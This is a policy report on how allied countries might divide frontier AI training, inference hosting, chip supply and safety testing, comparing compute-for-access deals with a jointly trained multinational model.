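# Dividing frontier AI among allied countries: who trains, who hosts, who checks safety

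## What would be divided, and who holds it now

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that perform at or near the best level of their day. American companies have built all the leading ones since 2023. Several proposals would divide the work among allied countries. Some countries would train the models, and others would run them in their data centres, supply chips, energy or money, or check that the models are safe.

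Suppose a company trains a model in Texas, a data centre in Norway runs it for customers across Europe, and the AI Security Institute in London, a British government body, tests it before release. Each country then handles one task, and the three tasks have quite different requirements.

The company in Texas trains the model. Training usually begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from very large data sets. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as hard mathematics problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. American firms now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

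A large training run occupies many closely linked chips for weeks or months. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates the cost of a leading run in 2025 at about $480 million, excluding staff pay, and the hardware of a leading cluster at $3 billion. The method behind these estimates has significant limitations, according to the memo. The power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025). Training also takes a concentration of very good researchers. Abecassis and colleagues think a lack of such people is part of why Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite having abundant chips and data.

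Training produces a set of numbers, the weights, which Chatham House, the London think tank, describes as the learned parameters that determine a model's behaviour. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model, so training and use can happen in different countries. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, reports that four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to train a model on the data they carried, then fly home with the result. A customer who only sends requests to somebody else's model has no copy of the weights and loses access if the supplier stops the service, as happened with the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

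Running the model in Norway is inference, in which the data centre loads the weights and uses them to answer requests or carry out tasks. Unlike the cost of training, the cost of inference grows with the number of users. The hardware needs differ too. A model working through a long task has to keep a lot of text quickly accessible, so memory and the links between chips matter as well as raw speed. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for long-task inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on the industry, and most of the compute figures in this debate come from it.) The peak speed of a country's chips therefore shows only part of its capacity to host inference.

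It also needs a grid connection soon. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that how soon a site gets power affects its returns more than electricity prices or tax incentives do.

London's part is safety work. The term covers testing, safeguards, monitoring, security standards, incident reporting and the power to stop a model's training or use. Testing takes far fewer chips than a frontier training run, but it requires specialists, early access to the model, and enough time between the end of training and release to find a problem and act on it. The body that tests a model also may not have the power to stop it. The institute in the example could report that the model is dangerous, but it could not by itself halt a training run in Texas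 or switch off servers in Norway.

### Stages, inputs and shares

The arrangement between Texas, Norway and London splits the work on a model by stage, with each country handling one. In a split by input, one country supplies chips, another electricity, and another capital or researchers, but the model may still be trained and run in a single place.

In a joint programme, several states fund a single body that trains frontier models for all of them, and they divide the cost and the return. Abecassis and colleagues sketch such a body for "bridge powers" (others call them middle powers), countries with real AI capabilities but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. Members could contribute money, compute, data or talent and receive access and licensing rights in proportion, on the model of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Some international programmes go further with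 a work-share rule, which gives each member contracts or sites in proportion to what it pays.

The kind of split a country agrees to affects what it keeps if the partnership breaks down. The Norwegian host would keep its chips, power and perhaps a working copy of the weights, but would have no means of making the next model. A country that supplies an input has leverage because it can withhold that input, though it may never have had a model of its own. Members of a joint programme would have whatever the founding agreement gave them. Abecassis and colleagues leave those terms to the founders, who could license the models, run them centrally or release them openly.

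Most proposals mix these kinds of split. The memo proposes a joint programme and "a few core facilities" that draw on members' comparative advantages, which is a division by input, but leaves members to arrange inference according to their own needs. The Carnegie paper proposes pooling the geography, power generation, capital markets and supply chains of a coalition of democracies. No published proposal appears to assign training, inference and safety work to named countries in full detail, so anyone comparing the proposals has to fill in some of the assignments.

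### Who holds the compute

Countries hold unequal shares of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models, and the case for a joint effort usually starts from this imbalance. Abecassis and colleagues write that the United States controls about 75 per cent of global AI compute, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent.

The American and Chinese shares come from Epoch AI, which in May 2025 compared countries by the performance of the AI chip clusters it knew of. Epoch wrote that the United States *contains* three-quarters of that performance. The memo instead uses "controls", which a count by location can't support.

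The count was also partial. The memo's chart, from the same data set in October 2025, gives the United States 1,079,000 H100-equivalents, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries together 79,000, for a total of about 1.4 million. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed against one Nvidia H100; Google's TPU v7, for instance, counts as about 2.3, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. Only three months later, Epoch's database of chip sales put the world total above 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The older shares thus describe less than a tenth of the world's AI chips, those in publicly known clusters. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026), who used the same cluster data, treated the Chinese numbers as lower bounds for that reason.

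Epoch has since estimated the distribution another way, using customs records and domestic production figures. By this count, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share has been rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, puts it at 60 to 63 per cent a year for 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent for 2025 and 78 per cent for the first half of 2026. It also reports that China received 18 per cent of the chips by number, which is more than its 10 per cent share of compute, so the typical chip there is much weaker.

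That makes the American lead over China about five to one on the cluster data and about seven to one on the customs data. In December 2026, however, 80,000 Hours wrote that the United States has "roughly 16 times China's AI computing power". The market commentator Shayne Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, traces the number to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and describes it more narrowly, as an advantage in *training* compute. The think tank used it to estimate that Chinese models would trail by about 13 months if computing power were the only factor.

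The narrower description is more plausible. Training is only one use of AI chips, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) found that the leading developers account for less than half of the world's capacity, so a ratio for training can differ greatly from a ratio for all chips. 80,000 Hours also gives a ratio of 50 to one for the computing power that each country makes. That must mean chips that each country's companies design, since factories in Taiwan produce most of the American ones. The customs figures are the ones to use for judging where allied data centres could run models today.

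Even these figures are uncertain for China. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. ChinaTalk is confident of that number only to within an order of magnitude.

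AI compute can be located in one country, owned by a company from a second and used by a company from a third. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, wherever it was located. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. 80,000 Hours reports that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway.

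Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found the same mismatch across the whole supply chain, which they divide into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions, but Swiss territory hosts only one. Vietnam's companies hold one, and its territory hosts four. They note that neither headquarters nor territory establishes government control by itself. An ally that offers to host should therefore ask who will own the chips and who will have priority in using them.

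Few allies have much to offer yet. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. They found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea. Public data can miss undisclosed clusters, which also made the older shares unreliable, but it is hard to imagine that Europe has enough hidden computing power to change this comparison.

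The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, according to Abecassis and colleagues. Half a million chips would be a tenth of Google's present holding if each had the computing power of one H100. Newer chips are each as powerful as several H100s, so the fraction would be higher. But Google will keep buying chips, and Epoch AI finds that the capacity of newly sold chips doubles every nine months.

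### Chips, energy, money, people and testing

The allies' position in the chip supply chain is much stronger. American firms have about 85 per cent of the chip design market, according to somewhat dated figures in MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map*. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to fabricate about 90 per cent of advanced chips. It also does the advanced packaging that joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes.

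The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung are leading makers of that memory. Japan is strong earlier in the supply chain. If the unsigned *AI Supply Chain Physical Flow Visualization* is right, Japan accounts for 55 per cent of silicon wafers and 70 per cent of photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used in printing circuits.

China's difficulties suggest how much these positions matter. The American and Dutch governments have blocked sales of ASML's most advanced machines to China since 2019, and American rules have barred sales of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. According to 80,000 Hours, Huawei could fit Chinese-made memory in only about 16 per cent of its AI chips in 2026. But controlling one component does not bring a country closer to having a model. South Korea supplies memory to the whole industry, yet by Carnegie's count it has no large cluster of its own in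 operation.

Chatham House thinks energy may give middle powers more leverage than any other input. The Gulf states have cheap fossil fuel, and Canada, Sweden and Finland have cool climates that reduce the energy a data centre needs. But speed also affects how countries rank. The Carnegie model puts the United States and the United Arab Emirates first largely because projects there move fastest, and Germany last because its projects wait longest.

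Capital is as unevenly distributed as compute. Private investment in AI in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to MeriTalk's report on Stanford's AI Index. Chatham House puts the 2024 figures at $4.5 billion in Britain and $109.1 billion in the United States.

Abecassis and colleagues find that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. A Canadian who has spent ten years at a company in San Francisco would count among the 87, so the figure shows whom a joint programme might try to recruit but gives little indication of who is available now. The Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, as measured by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. Chatham House notes that Britain nurtured DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for around $500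 million.

Britain's clearest asset today is public testing. Its AI Security Institute has measured how far Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the American frontier, and found that models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro match closed models from four to seven months earlier, NDTV reports. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The British institute sees the gap closing, while CAISI sees it widening. Anyone planning to give testing to one country would have to decide whose measurements count.

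The table compares the main positions. It is selective, and a dash does not mean a country has nothing to offer in that column.

| Country or region | Frontier training and compute | Chip supply chain | Energy, capital, people, testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Every frontier model since 2023; about 72% of compute supplied since 2022 | Most chip design | Largest private investment; public testing at CAISI |
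| China | Close behind in models; about 10% of compute supplied since 2022 | Own chips, but short of advanced machines and memory | More than half of top AI researchers, by origin |
| European Union | About 5% of compute on the partial 2025 count | Lithography machines (Netherlands) | Cool sites in Sweden and Finland; long waits for power in Germany |
| United Kingdom | — | — | Public testing at the AI Security Institute |
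| Taiwan | — | Fabrication and advanced packaging | — |
| South Korea | No major publicly known cluster in operation | High-bandwidth memory | — |
| Japan | — | Wafers and photoresists | — |
| United Arab Emirates | — | — | Cheap energy; fast construction |
| Canada | — | — | Cool climate and clean power |

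## First view: the United States trains, its allies host, supply and use

The easiest division of labour to arrange is close to the existing one. American companies would keep training the frontier models, while allied countries would host data centres to run them, supply parts and machinery, and use the models in their own industries. Much of the case for it comes from Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment who writes the policy blog *Threading the Needle*. Reed (2026), who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, summarises his preferred approach as an "allied-scale division of labour".

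Leicht expects that most countries without frontier models will, by default, bear the risks of AI and get few of the benefits. He argues in *Import Imperatives* that a cheaper, slightly older model often won't be good enough to prevent this, because countries use AI in competition with others. A manufacturer with a weaker model may lose orders to a rival with a stronger one. A government office has to process the legal challenges and regulatory filings that other people write with their models. Attackers will have access to stolen or openly released models close to the frontier, and defenders with worse ones start at a disadvantage. Leicht admits that all this is uncertain, but thinks it likely enough that a responsible government should not give up access to the best models.

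The harm from a lag of a few months is less clear. In the interview, Leicht granted that when a product takes 24 months to get off the production line, a rival gains little by learning of a new material a few months earlier. The lead matters more once companies automate their factories and feed test results straight back into the next design, because whoever starts earlier then stays ahead in every round. The value of guaranteed access to the best model therefore depends partly on whether and when companies automate in this way.

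Leicht thinks allies are very unlikely to build such a model themselves. He writes that even the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China would at best match the computing capacity America had the year before. Allies would therefore have to buy, and many governments assume they will always be able to.

In May 2026 Leicht disputed this in *Cut Off*. Selling one more software licence costs Microsoft almost nothing, so it gains by selling to everyone. But every answer from an AI model uses chips that could serve another customer, and the leading developers keep running short of chips. Efficiency gains will make last year's model cheap, but the newest models have been getting more expensive.

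Security restrictions reduce the supply further. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and gave access to a short list of American corporations. OpenAI then restricted a comparable model. Leicht expects Washington to turn such restrictions into a general rule and, in time, use them as leverage in unrelated disputes. Allied firms might then wait months for a new model and get it only inside a chatbot or coding tool. If he is right, a country that wants the best models will have to offer something besides money.

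### A compute-for-access deal

Leicht would have allies offer computing capacity. Suppose Canada wants a guarantee that its companies will get Anthropic's newest models. The Canadian government finds a site, approves the building quickly and secures a grid connection. A cloud company such as Amazon pays for the data centre and fills it with chips. Anthropic rents the chips to run its models for customers. In return, Anthropic promises in writing to sell in Canada any model it sells in the United States. Leicht calls this access parity.

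The main attraction for the companies is speed. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the benchmark for a big data centre is realistically 18 to 24 months, and that a country able to deliver about a gigawatt in one to two years could probably get parity in exchange. He said the companies would also like to spread their political risk, because opposition to data centres is growing in the United States, but they can't wait four years for a building. Many allies would struggle to meet his benchmark today. *The Compute Coalition*, the Carnegie paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, estimates that projects take an average of 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, and two to three years in most of the countries it covers.

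The deal also needs a penalty for breaking it, and Leicht proposes using the electricity supply. The contract would make the power, or its low price, conditional on access to frontier models. If the companies broke their promise, they would have no power to run their chips. By the Carnegie estimate, a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so the threat is serious once the site is running.

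It is much weaker before then. The chips are the most expensive part of a data centre and usually arrive at the end of construction, so until then a company can abandon the project fairly cheaply. The contract would also have to bind two companies, because in the Canadian example Anthropic makes the promise but Amazon owns the building.

Access parity guarantees only equal treatment. Anthropic's Fable 5 went off the market in June 2026 after an American export control, and Leicht pointed out that this would not have breached a parity clause, because Americans couldn't use the model either. Commercial parity also doesn't cover restricted releases such as Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shares Mythos with selected firms. To join such releases, allied companies would have to meet security standards that probably come from the US government, including rules about ties to China, and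 hosting a data centre would help only a little.

So the deal works best against ordinary commercial favouritism, in which a developer short of chips serves American customers first. Leicht describes it as insurance against economic divergence. The deal protects much less against the security restrictions that his essay puts first among the reasons for scarcity.

Leicht would rather see allies sign with AI companies than with the US government. He cites the Technology Prosperity Deal between Britain and the United States, which he had once presented as a model. The deal stalled in December 2025 after the American side brought food safety standards into the negotiations. Washington wants many things from Britain and can delay a technology agreement to get any of them, whereas an AI company mostly wants computing capacity. A company with billions of dollars in foreign data centres also has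 a reason to lobby Washington for exemptions. Reed doubted that such lobbying would have much effect if the government were really alarmed. Leicht answered that it only has to work in less alarming cases.

But companies back out too. Leicht reports that OpenAI reneged on the British part of Stargate, its data-centre programme, citing copyright rules and energy prices. It also partly withdrew from Stargate Norway, which is now a Microsoft project. His examples support strict contracts more than they support trusting companies over governments.

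In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht wants the ally's government to negotiate a framework agreement with each major developer. The agreement would cover what the government receives and the terms on which private firms can sign their own contracts. Without one, a firm that buys access through a standard subscription depends on a young company that often changes its prices and products.

Several other writers have made similar proposals. In *Compute in Australia*, Walker compares hosting compute to holding uranium. Australia gave up acquiring nuclear weapons but kept some influence over nuclear politics through its uranium deposits, and it could likewise host much of the world's AI compute without training a frontier model. Chatham House advises middle powers to exchange specialised capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to models or compute, so a country without spare electricity could offer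 something else. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published a call for middle powers to insist on equal commercial terms with American companies.

Nobody seems to have signed such a deal yet. Leicht said in June 2026 that he knew of no agreement that guaranteed frontier access. The UAE had struggled even to get Washington's permission to import the chips, so it was in no position to ask for more. The Norwegian talks took place before access became an urgent worry. Leicht expects guarantees to appear as allies negotiate larger projects, but he calls the whole subject "somewhat hypothetical".

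The advocates also disagree about what a host should offer. Leicht suggests subsidised electricity. The Carnegie paper argues that subsidising electricity for data centres is probably a waste of money, because a project that gets connected to the grid will earn enough without it. It proposes faster approval instead, in return for commitments such as paying for grid upgrades. This would suit a host government better, since quick approval costs the treasury little and is worth a great deal to the company. But the paper acknowledges that a shortened review may miss environmental damage and a rushed connection may strain an old grid.

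### Factories, machines and data

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argues that a country with no spare electricity can still take part in the arrangement by making things. He reasons that as intelligence becomes cheap, whatever it can't replace becomes more valuable. An AI system might design a new medicine, but someone still has to test it and build the plant that makes it. Leicht advises allies to find such a bottleneck in their own economies and become hard to replace there, as the Netherlands and Taiwan already are in chipmaking. He suggests robotics for South Korea and Japan, industrial capacity for Germany and Japan, and specialised data for Israel and Singapore.

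He thinks Washington would pay for this because, in his view, AI multiplies whatever capacity a country already has, and allies would add to that capacity. To use invented numbers, suppose American industry produces 100 units and Chinese industry 150, and that American models raise output by 40 per cent and Chinese models by 20 per cent. China would still lead, by 180 to 140. If allies that produce 60 units also used the American models, the combined output would be 224. Without allies, the United States would need models that raise output by 80 per cent to draw level with China.

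The example assumes that models raise output equally everywhere and that allied output counts fully as American strength, and neither is certain. But Leicht's argument depends only on the weaker claim that a narrow lead in models may not make up for a smaller industrial base.

His autumn 2026 essay "Alliance Engine" applies the idea to Europe by pairing European industrial data with American models. A machine-tool maker in Stuttgart, for instance, may have decades of records of how its products wear and fail, which an American developer could not easily collect.

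The plan is politically attractive because Germany would not have to become an AI developer and could present the policy as support for industries that voters already value. The investment would also keep some of its worth if AI turned out to matter less than Leicht expects, because Germany would still have better factories.

However, the United States is also trying to bring some of the same industries home, a problem Leicht discusses in *Forging a Pax Silica*. If an ally expects American demand to collapse once American factories are ready, it has little reason to expand production. It may also fear that close cooperation teaches its competitors. If ASML helped the United States make extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines at scale, the Netherlands could lose the advantage it had brought to the deal. European companies have already sold machinery to Chinese firms that later copied it and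 competed with them. Suppliers of raw materials face less of this risk because their mines can't be moved.

### What the coalition would do together

Leicht mostly writes from the ally's side. The Carnegie paper adds an argument aimed at Washington, that the United States can't build all the data centres it needs at home. It cites an estimate that AI data centres will probably use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. The American grid has about 1,250 gigawatts of capacity, and by one estimate it added only around 50 gigawatts of steady supply between 2000 and 2023. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centres. The law also requires many foreign customers to keep some of their data in their own countries.

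The Gulf states can build quickly, but they are exposed to attack, and together they generated about 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. The United States, its main allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone.

Nie Duncan, Constant and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem*, also see partnerships abroad as a way to ease the limits on building at home. They add that American companies and politicians must rebuild domestic trust in AI, which foreign data centres alone would not do.

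All this depends on a prediction that American construction will slow down. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth in the Carnegie ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Until that happens, companies have some reasons to build abroad, but building in Texas will often be more profitable.

The Carnegie paper proposes a loose network with no formal international structure, and most of the joint steps it proposes for governments are modest. Members would speed up the screening of each other's investments by bodies such as the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which checks foreign purchases for security risks. They would recognise each other's safety tests and adopt common rules on transparency and outside testing, so that developers don't face different rules in every country. They might also agree on how to tax AI agents,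 to stop countries undercutting one another.

The paper suggests roles for specific countries in two areas, critical minerals and safety research. India, Japan and the United States, which use large amounts of these minerals, could guarantee purchases from new mines, and South Korea could provide cheap finance and technical help. The United States and Britain would be among the main partners in joint safety research, since both have well-resourced AI security institutes.

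The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule sorted countries into tiers, partly by their security relationship with the United States, and gave each tier different access to advanced chips. The Carnegie paper's bolder proposal is to consider a version that the United States negotiates with its allies, in which members get better terms and keep shared standards for data-centre security. This would steer new data centres towards democracies. The paper proposes no similar allocation of frontier training, and it warns countries not to lock themselves into detailed rules too soon.

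Two industry leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, also proposed a coalition at the G7 in June 2026.

### What Washington is offering

The US government has two programmes of this kind. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, announced one of them, the Pax Silica initiative, in December 2025. As Leicht describes it, allies would get a share in American software and AI infrastructure, and the United States would get access to their semiconductor manufacturing, critical minerals and advanced production. The initiative is close to Leicht's own proposal, and he welcomed it. He thinks an alliance based on mutual need can survive changes of government better than one based on shared values, as long as each side keeps making something the other wants.

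But Pax Silica describes an exchange only in outline. The Carnegie paper calls it a good first step, but finds few signs of how the administration would carry it out beyond a planned investment consortium and the American AI Exports Program. It also says officials probably have mainly the Gulf in mind for data centres. A Dutch minister could learn from Pax Silica that Washington values lithography, but not which models the Netherlands would get access to in return, or how much access it would get.

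President Trump created the AI exports program by executive order in July 2025, and the Commerce Department runs it, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. Companies form consortia and offer a "full-stack" package, which can include energy infrastructure, data centres, chips, models and applications. The consortia then compete for federal support to sell their packages abroad, as the think tank CNAS explains in *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026).

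The Atlantic Council lists further parts that the White House announced at a 2026 summit in India. Leading AI companies from partner countries could integrate their products with the American ones, new financing would come through bodies such as the World Bank and the Export-Import Bank, and a technology corps within the Peace Corps would help public services abroad use AI.

Foreign companies can therefore join American-led consortia as well as buy from them. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, gives the examples of a German cybersecurity firm, a Japanese data-centre manufacturer and a British cloud provider. CSIS, in *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone*, argues that the administration should include such firms because the United States is much less likely to out-compete China without them.

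But the program gives tasks to companies, not countries, and it has barely begun. The Commerce Department asked for proposals between April and June 2026, and in August the program was still in its "inception phase", according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). The Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* lists the choices that will determine the program's course, including which packages to favour and which countries to approach first. An ally can't yet tell from the program whether Washington wants it as a host, a supplier or just a buyer.

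Leicht tried to answer some of those questions with Sam Winter-Levy, Liam Patell and Sarosh Nagar in the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026). They propose concentrating on treaty allies and important "swing states" in the Global South. They argue that the market alone won't serve these countries well enough because buyers often can't judge AI's long-term value to them, sellers struggle to coordinate and finance a full package, and a company may prefer a rich customer to a strategically important one.

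They want the government to organize exporters into consortia, use diplomacy to learn what buyers need and address their worries about sovereignty, and reduce the financial risk of projects in countries short of capital. A few early successes would serve as models for the rest. The report warns against selling chips for national AI projects that are unlikely to succeed, and Leicht likewise advises buyers against such projects.

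Winter-Levy is an author of both the Foundation for American Innovation report and the Carnegie paper, and Leicht commented on the Carnegie paper, according to its acknowledgments. Agreement between the report and the paper is therefore weaker support for the view than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

### Would integration deepen dependence?

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, objected in October 2026 that integration of this kind deepens capture. For example, a hospital that builds its records, staff training and diagnostic tools around one American supplier will find it expensive to leave. Once thousands of institutions have done the same, their government will find it hard to refuse what the supplier or Washington asks for.

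Advocates of exports supply some of the best evidence for this. The Foundation for American Innovation report argues for "embedding U.S. technology and standards before credible alternatives emerge". The Washington Examiner piece says a country's choice of vendor becomes "nearly impossible to reverse once the infrastructure is in place". It gives this as a reason for America to hurry, though a buyer could also take it as a reason to wait.

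Others had made related complaints earlier. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) criticised the administration for treating the rest of the world as a market that either America or China must supply entirely. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, thinks Washington is offering countries "sovereign AI" on its own terms while many of them want to depend on it less. The Institute for Progress wants the exports program to succeed, but it also expects some buyers to see long-term partnerships as coercive. It notes that Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have strong incentives to deal with both Washington and Beijing.

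Leicht replies, in part, that refusing American models would leave a country worse off. A government that backs a weaker national developer will be tempted to push its own offices and companies into using the product. He jokes that French civil servants spend the first five minutes of every meeting trying to log into the state's substitute for Zoom, then give up and phone each other. He thinks that if governments pushed weaker AI in the same way, whole industries would lose their competitiveness. Such projects also fail slowly, so a government can spend years believing that it has the problem under control.

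He also thinks a careful buyer can limit the dependence, and *Import Imperatives* suggests remedies for different risks. If a supplier keeps raising its prices, the buyer needs software that can switch to another company's model. If suppliers ration access because they want the chips for something else, it helps to have contracts with several of them and data centres in several places. He offers only partial protection against a complete cut-off. A country could run its most sensitive systems on its own secure infrastructure, and European allies could keep a developer such as Mistral, the French AI company, as a shared fallback.

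The Carnegie paper adds that a country can more easily regulate and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into it than with one that serves it from another continent. A host can tax the data centre, inspect it and require work with local partners. The paper compares a large host to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and argues that a single-digit share of the world's AI compute would be enough to do real damage if a country could credibly switch it off. But it concedes that foreign companies would still operate most of these sites, and that a model running in a local data centre soon falls behind without updates from its developer.

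These replies work better for a host than for a supplier. A developer can withdraw a model in a day, and a host can cut the power just as fast, though it would also lose the service and deter future investors. If the Netherlands stopped exporting lithography machines, existing machines would keep making chips, and the damage would build up over years. South Korea could hurt the industry sooner by withholding memory chips, but its own companies would lose their largest customers. An ally that wants leverage to protect its access to models would therefore do well to host a large data centre as well as have a place in the supply chain.

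In Reed's summary of the interview with Leicht, the United States would still have more leverage than its allies, and it would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and cut them out.

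## Second view: allies train one model together and run it at home

An ally that hosts data centres and supplies parts still depends on models it can't make. Several authors propose that allies end this dependence by training a frontier model together. A joint programme would pay for the training, and each member would run the finished model in its own data centres. The authors disagree about what this would cost and whether the United States should be a member.

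### One training bill, many users

Abecassis and colleagues begin by arguing that a country that adopts American or Chinese models becomes dependent on suppliers who could copy its data, withhold their best capabilities, worsen their terms or end the service. But if it limits its use of those models, countries that use them freely pull ahead in industry, science and military power. They think public services are especially exposed, because citizens can't take their tax returns to a different state the way a company can switch suppliers.

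The memo compares four strategies: importing closed models, adopting open ones, backing a national champion and joining a multinational partnership. It assesses whether each one keeps up with the frontier, protects sovereignty and is affordable, and concludes that only the partnership meets all three criteria. The memo adapts this comparison from the Public AI Network's "An Airbus for AI" and adds the partnership as an option. It tests importing in a weak form, as an ordinary subscription or licence, and omits Leicht's contract, under which a host can cut the power if the supplier breaks its promise.

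The economic argument is stronger. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a plain-language version of the memo, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. If ten countries each trained a similar model for $6.6 billion, they would spend $66 billion in total, but if they trained one model together and split the cost equally, each would spend $660 million. Sharing would not make inference cheaper, because its cost depends on the number of users.

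Most of those countries, however, would buy access to an American model rather than train one alone. For them, the $660 million is an extra expense that buys independence.

The programme would have fewer core facilities than members, because the authors want enough good researchers in one place. They also expect concentrated chips to keep a small performance advantage over dispersed ones. Rights would be licensed in proportion to members' contributions. Members would also have to agree on who may use what the researchers learn, since leading developers protect their methods mainly as trade secrets and rarely patent them.

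Companies in member countries would then adapt the shared model, for example by training it further for medicine or manufacturing. Abecassis and colleagues add that a jointly owned model is harder to withhold than one that a single state controls, because the owners have different interests and some would object. This seems right for members that already hold the weights, but less certain for a member that wants the next model after a quarrel with the others.

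The partnership would own its computing capacity and keep it in member countries as far as possible. It could start by renting, but the authors think long-term renting from foreign companies would recreate the dependence. They admit the partnership would still need American chips, so Washington could stop it from expanding.

### Airbus and the "capability club"

In *Public AI is the new multilateralism*, Jacob Taylor of the Brookings Institution and Joshua Tan of Metagov, a research group, propose that allies share a narrower part of the work. They call the project an "Airbus for AI", after the aircraft maker that European governments created in the 1970s to compete with Boeing. A joint public-private laboratory would carry out pre-training, the expensive first stage, and release a family of base models openly. Companies such as Mistral and Cohere would no longer each pay for their own base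 model and, according to Taylor and Tan, could move up to 70 per cent of their pre-training budgets to specialised models, distribution and products.

They don't explain how they reached 70 per cent, and the saving applies only to pre-training. American developers now devote most of their compute to later techniques such as reinforcement learning, so each company would still face large costs after sharing a base model. Open release also weakens the reason to join. A country that paid nothing could download the same base model as one that paid for a tenth of it, whereas the Blueprint's licences would give paying members something others lack.

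Taylor and Tan cite Apertus, an open model built in Switzerland, as a precedent. Computing centres and cloud companies in Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Singapore and Australia pooled computing capacity to run it for users. This is a case of countries sharing inference, but it doesn't show that they could share the training of a much larger model.

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, proposes a looser plan in *Capability club*. The EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea would form a club and coordinate their research on alternatives to today's methods, such as AI that learns to act in the physical world. France and Germany announced a Frontier AI Initiative of this kind in November 2025, with the backing of 30 leading researchers. Members would also exchange computing time, with the EU opening its AI gigafactories to partners in return for payment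 and access to their machines. The club would then offer its products to countries in the global south that now choose between American and Chinese ones.

An alternative method might lower the cost of reaching the frontier, but ECFR acknowledges that it would still need a lot of compute. Leicht calls such research a long shot, and he expects any better method to come from a developer that already has the most chips and researchers. A government could sensibly fund the search as one project among several, but it couldn't promise voters a frontier model on that basis.

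### DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence

Abecassis and colleagues argue that a partnership needn't match American spending. They cite DeepSeek and Mistral, which they say achieved performance "below but comparable to" frontier models for less money. The plain-language version omits the word "below".

Evidence from 2026 supports the more careful wording. The British and American government tests described earlier put DeepSeek V4 Pro between four and eight months behind the best closed models. That is impressive for a company with far fewer chips, but the memo is meant to show that bridge powers can "produce frontier AI models", and a developer that stays several months behind has not produced one.

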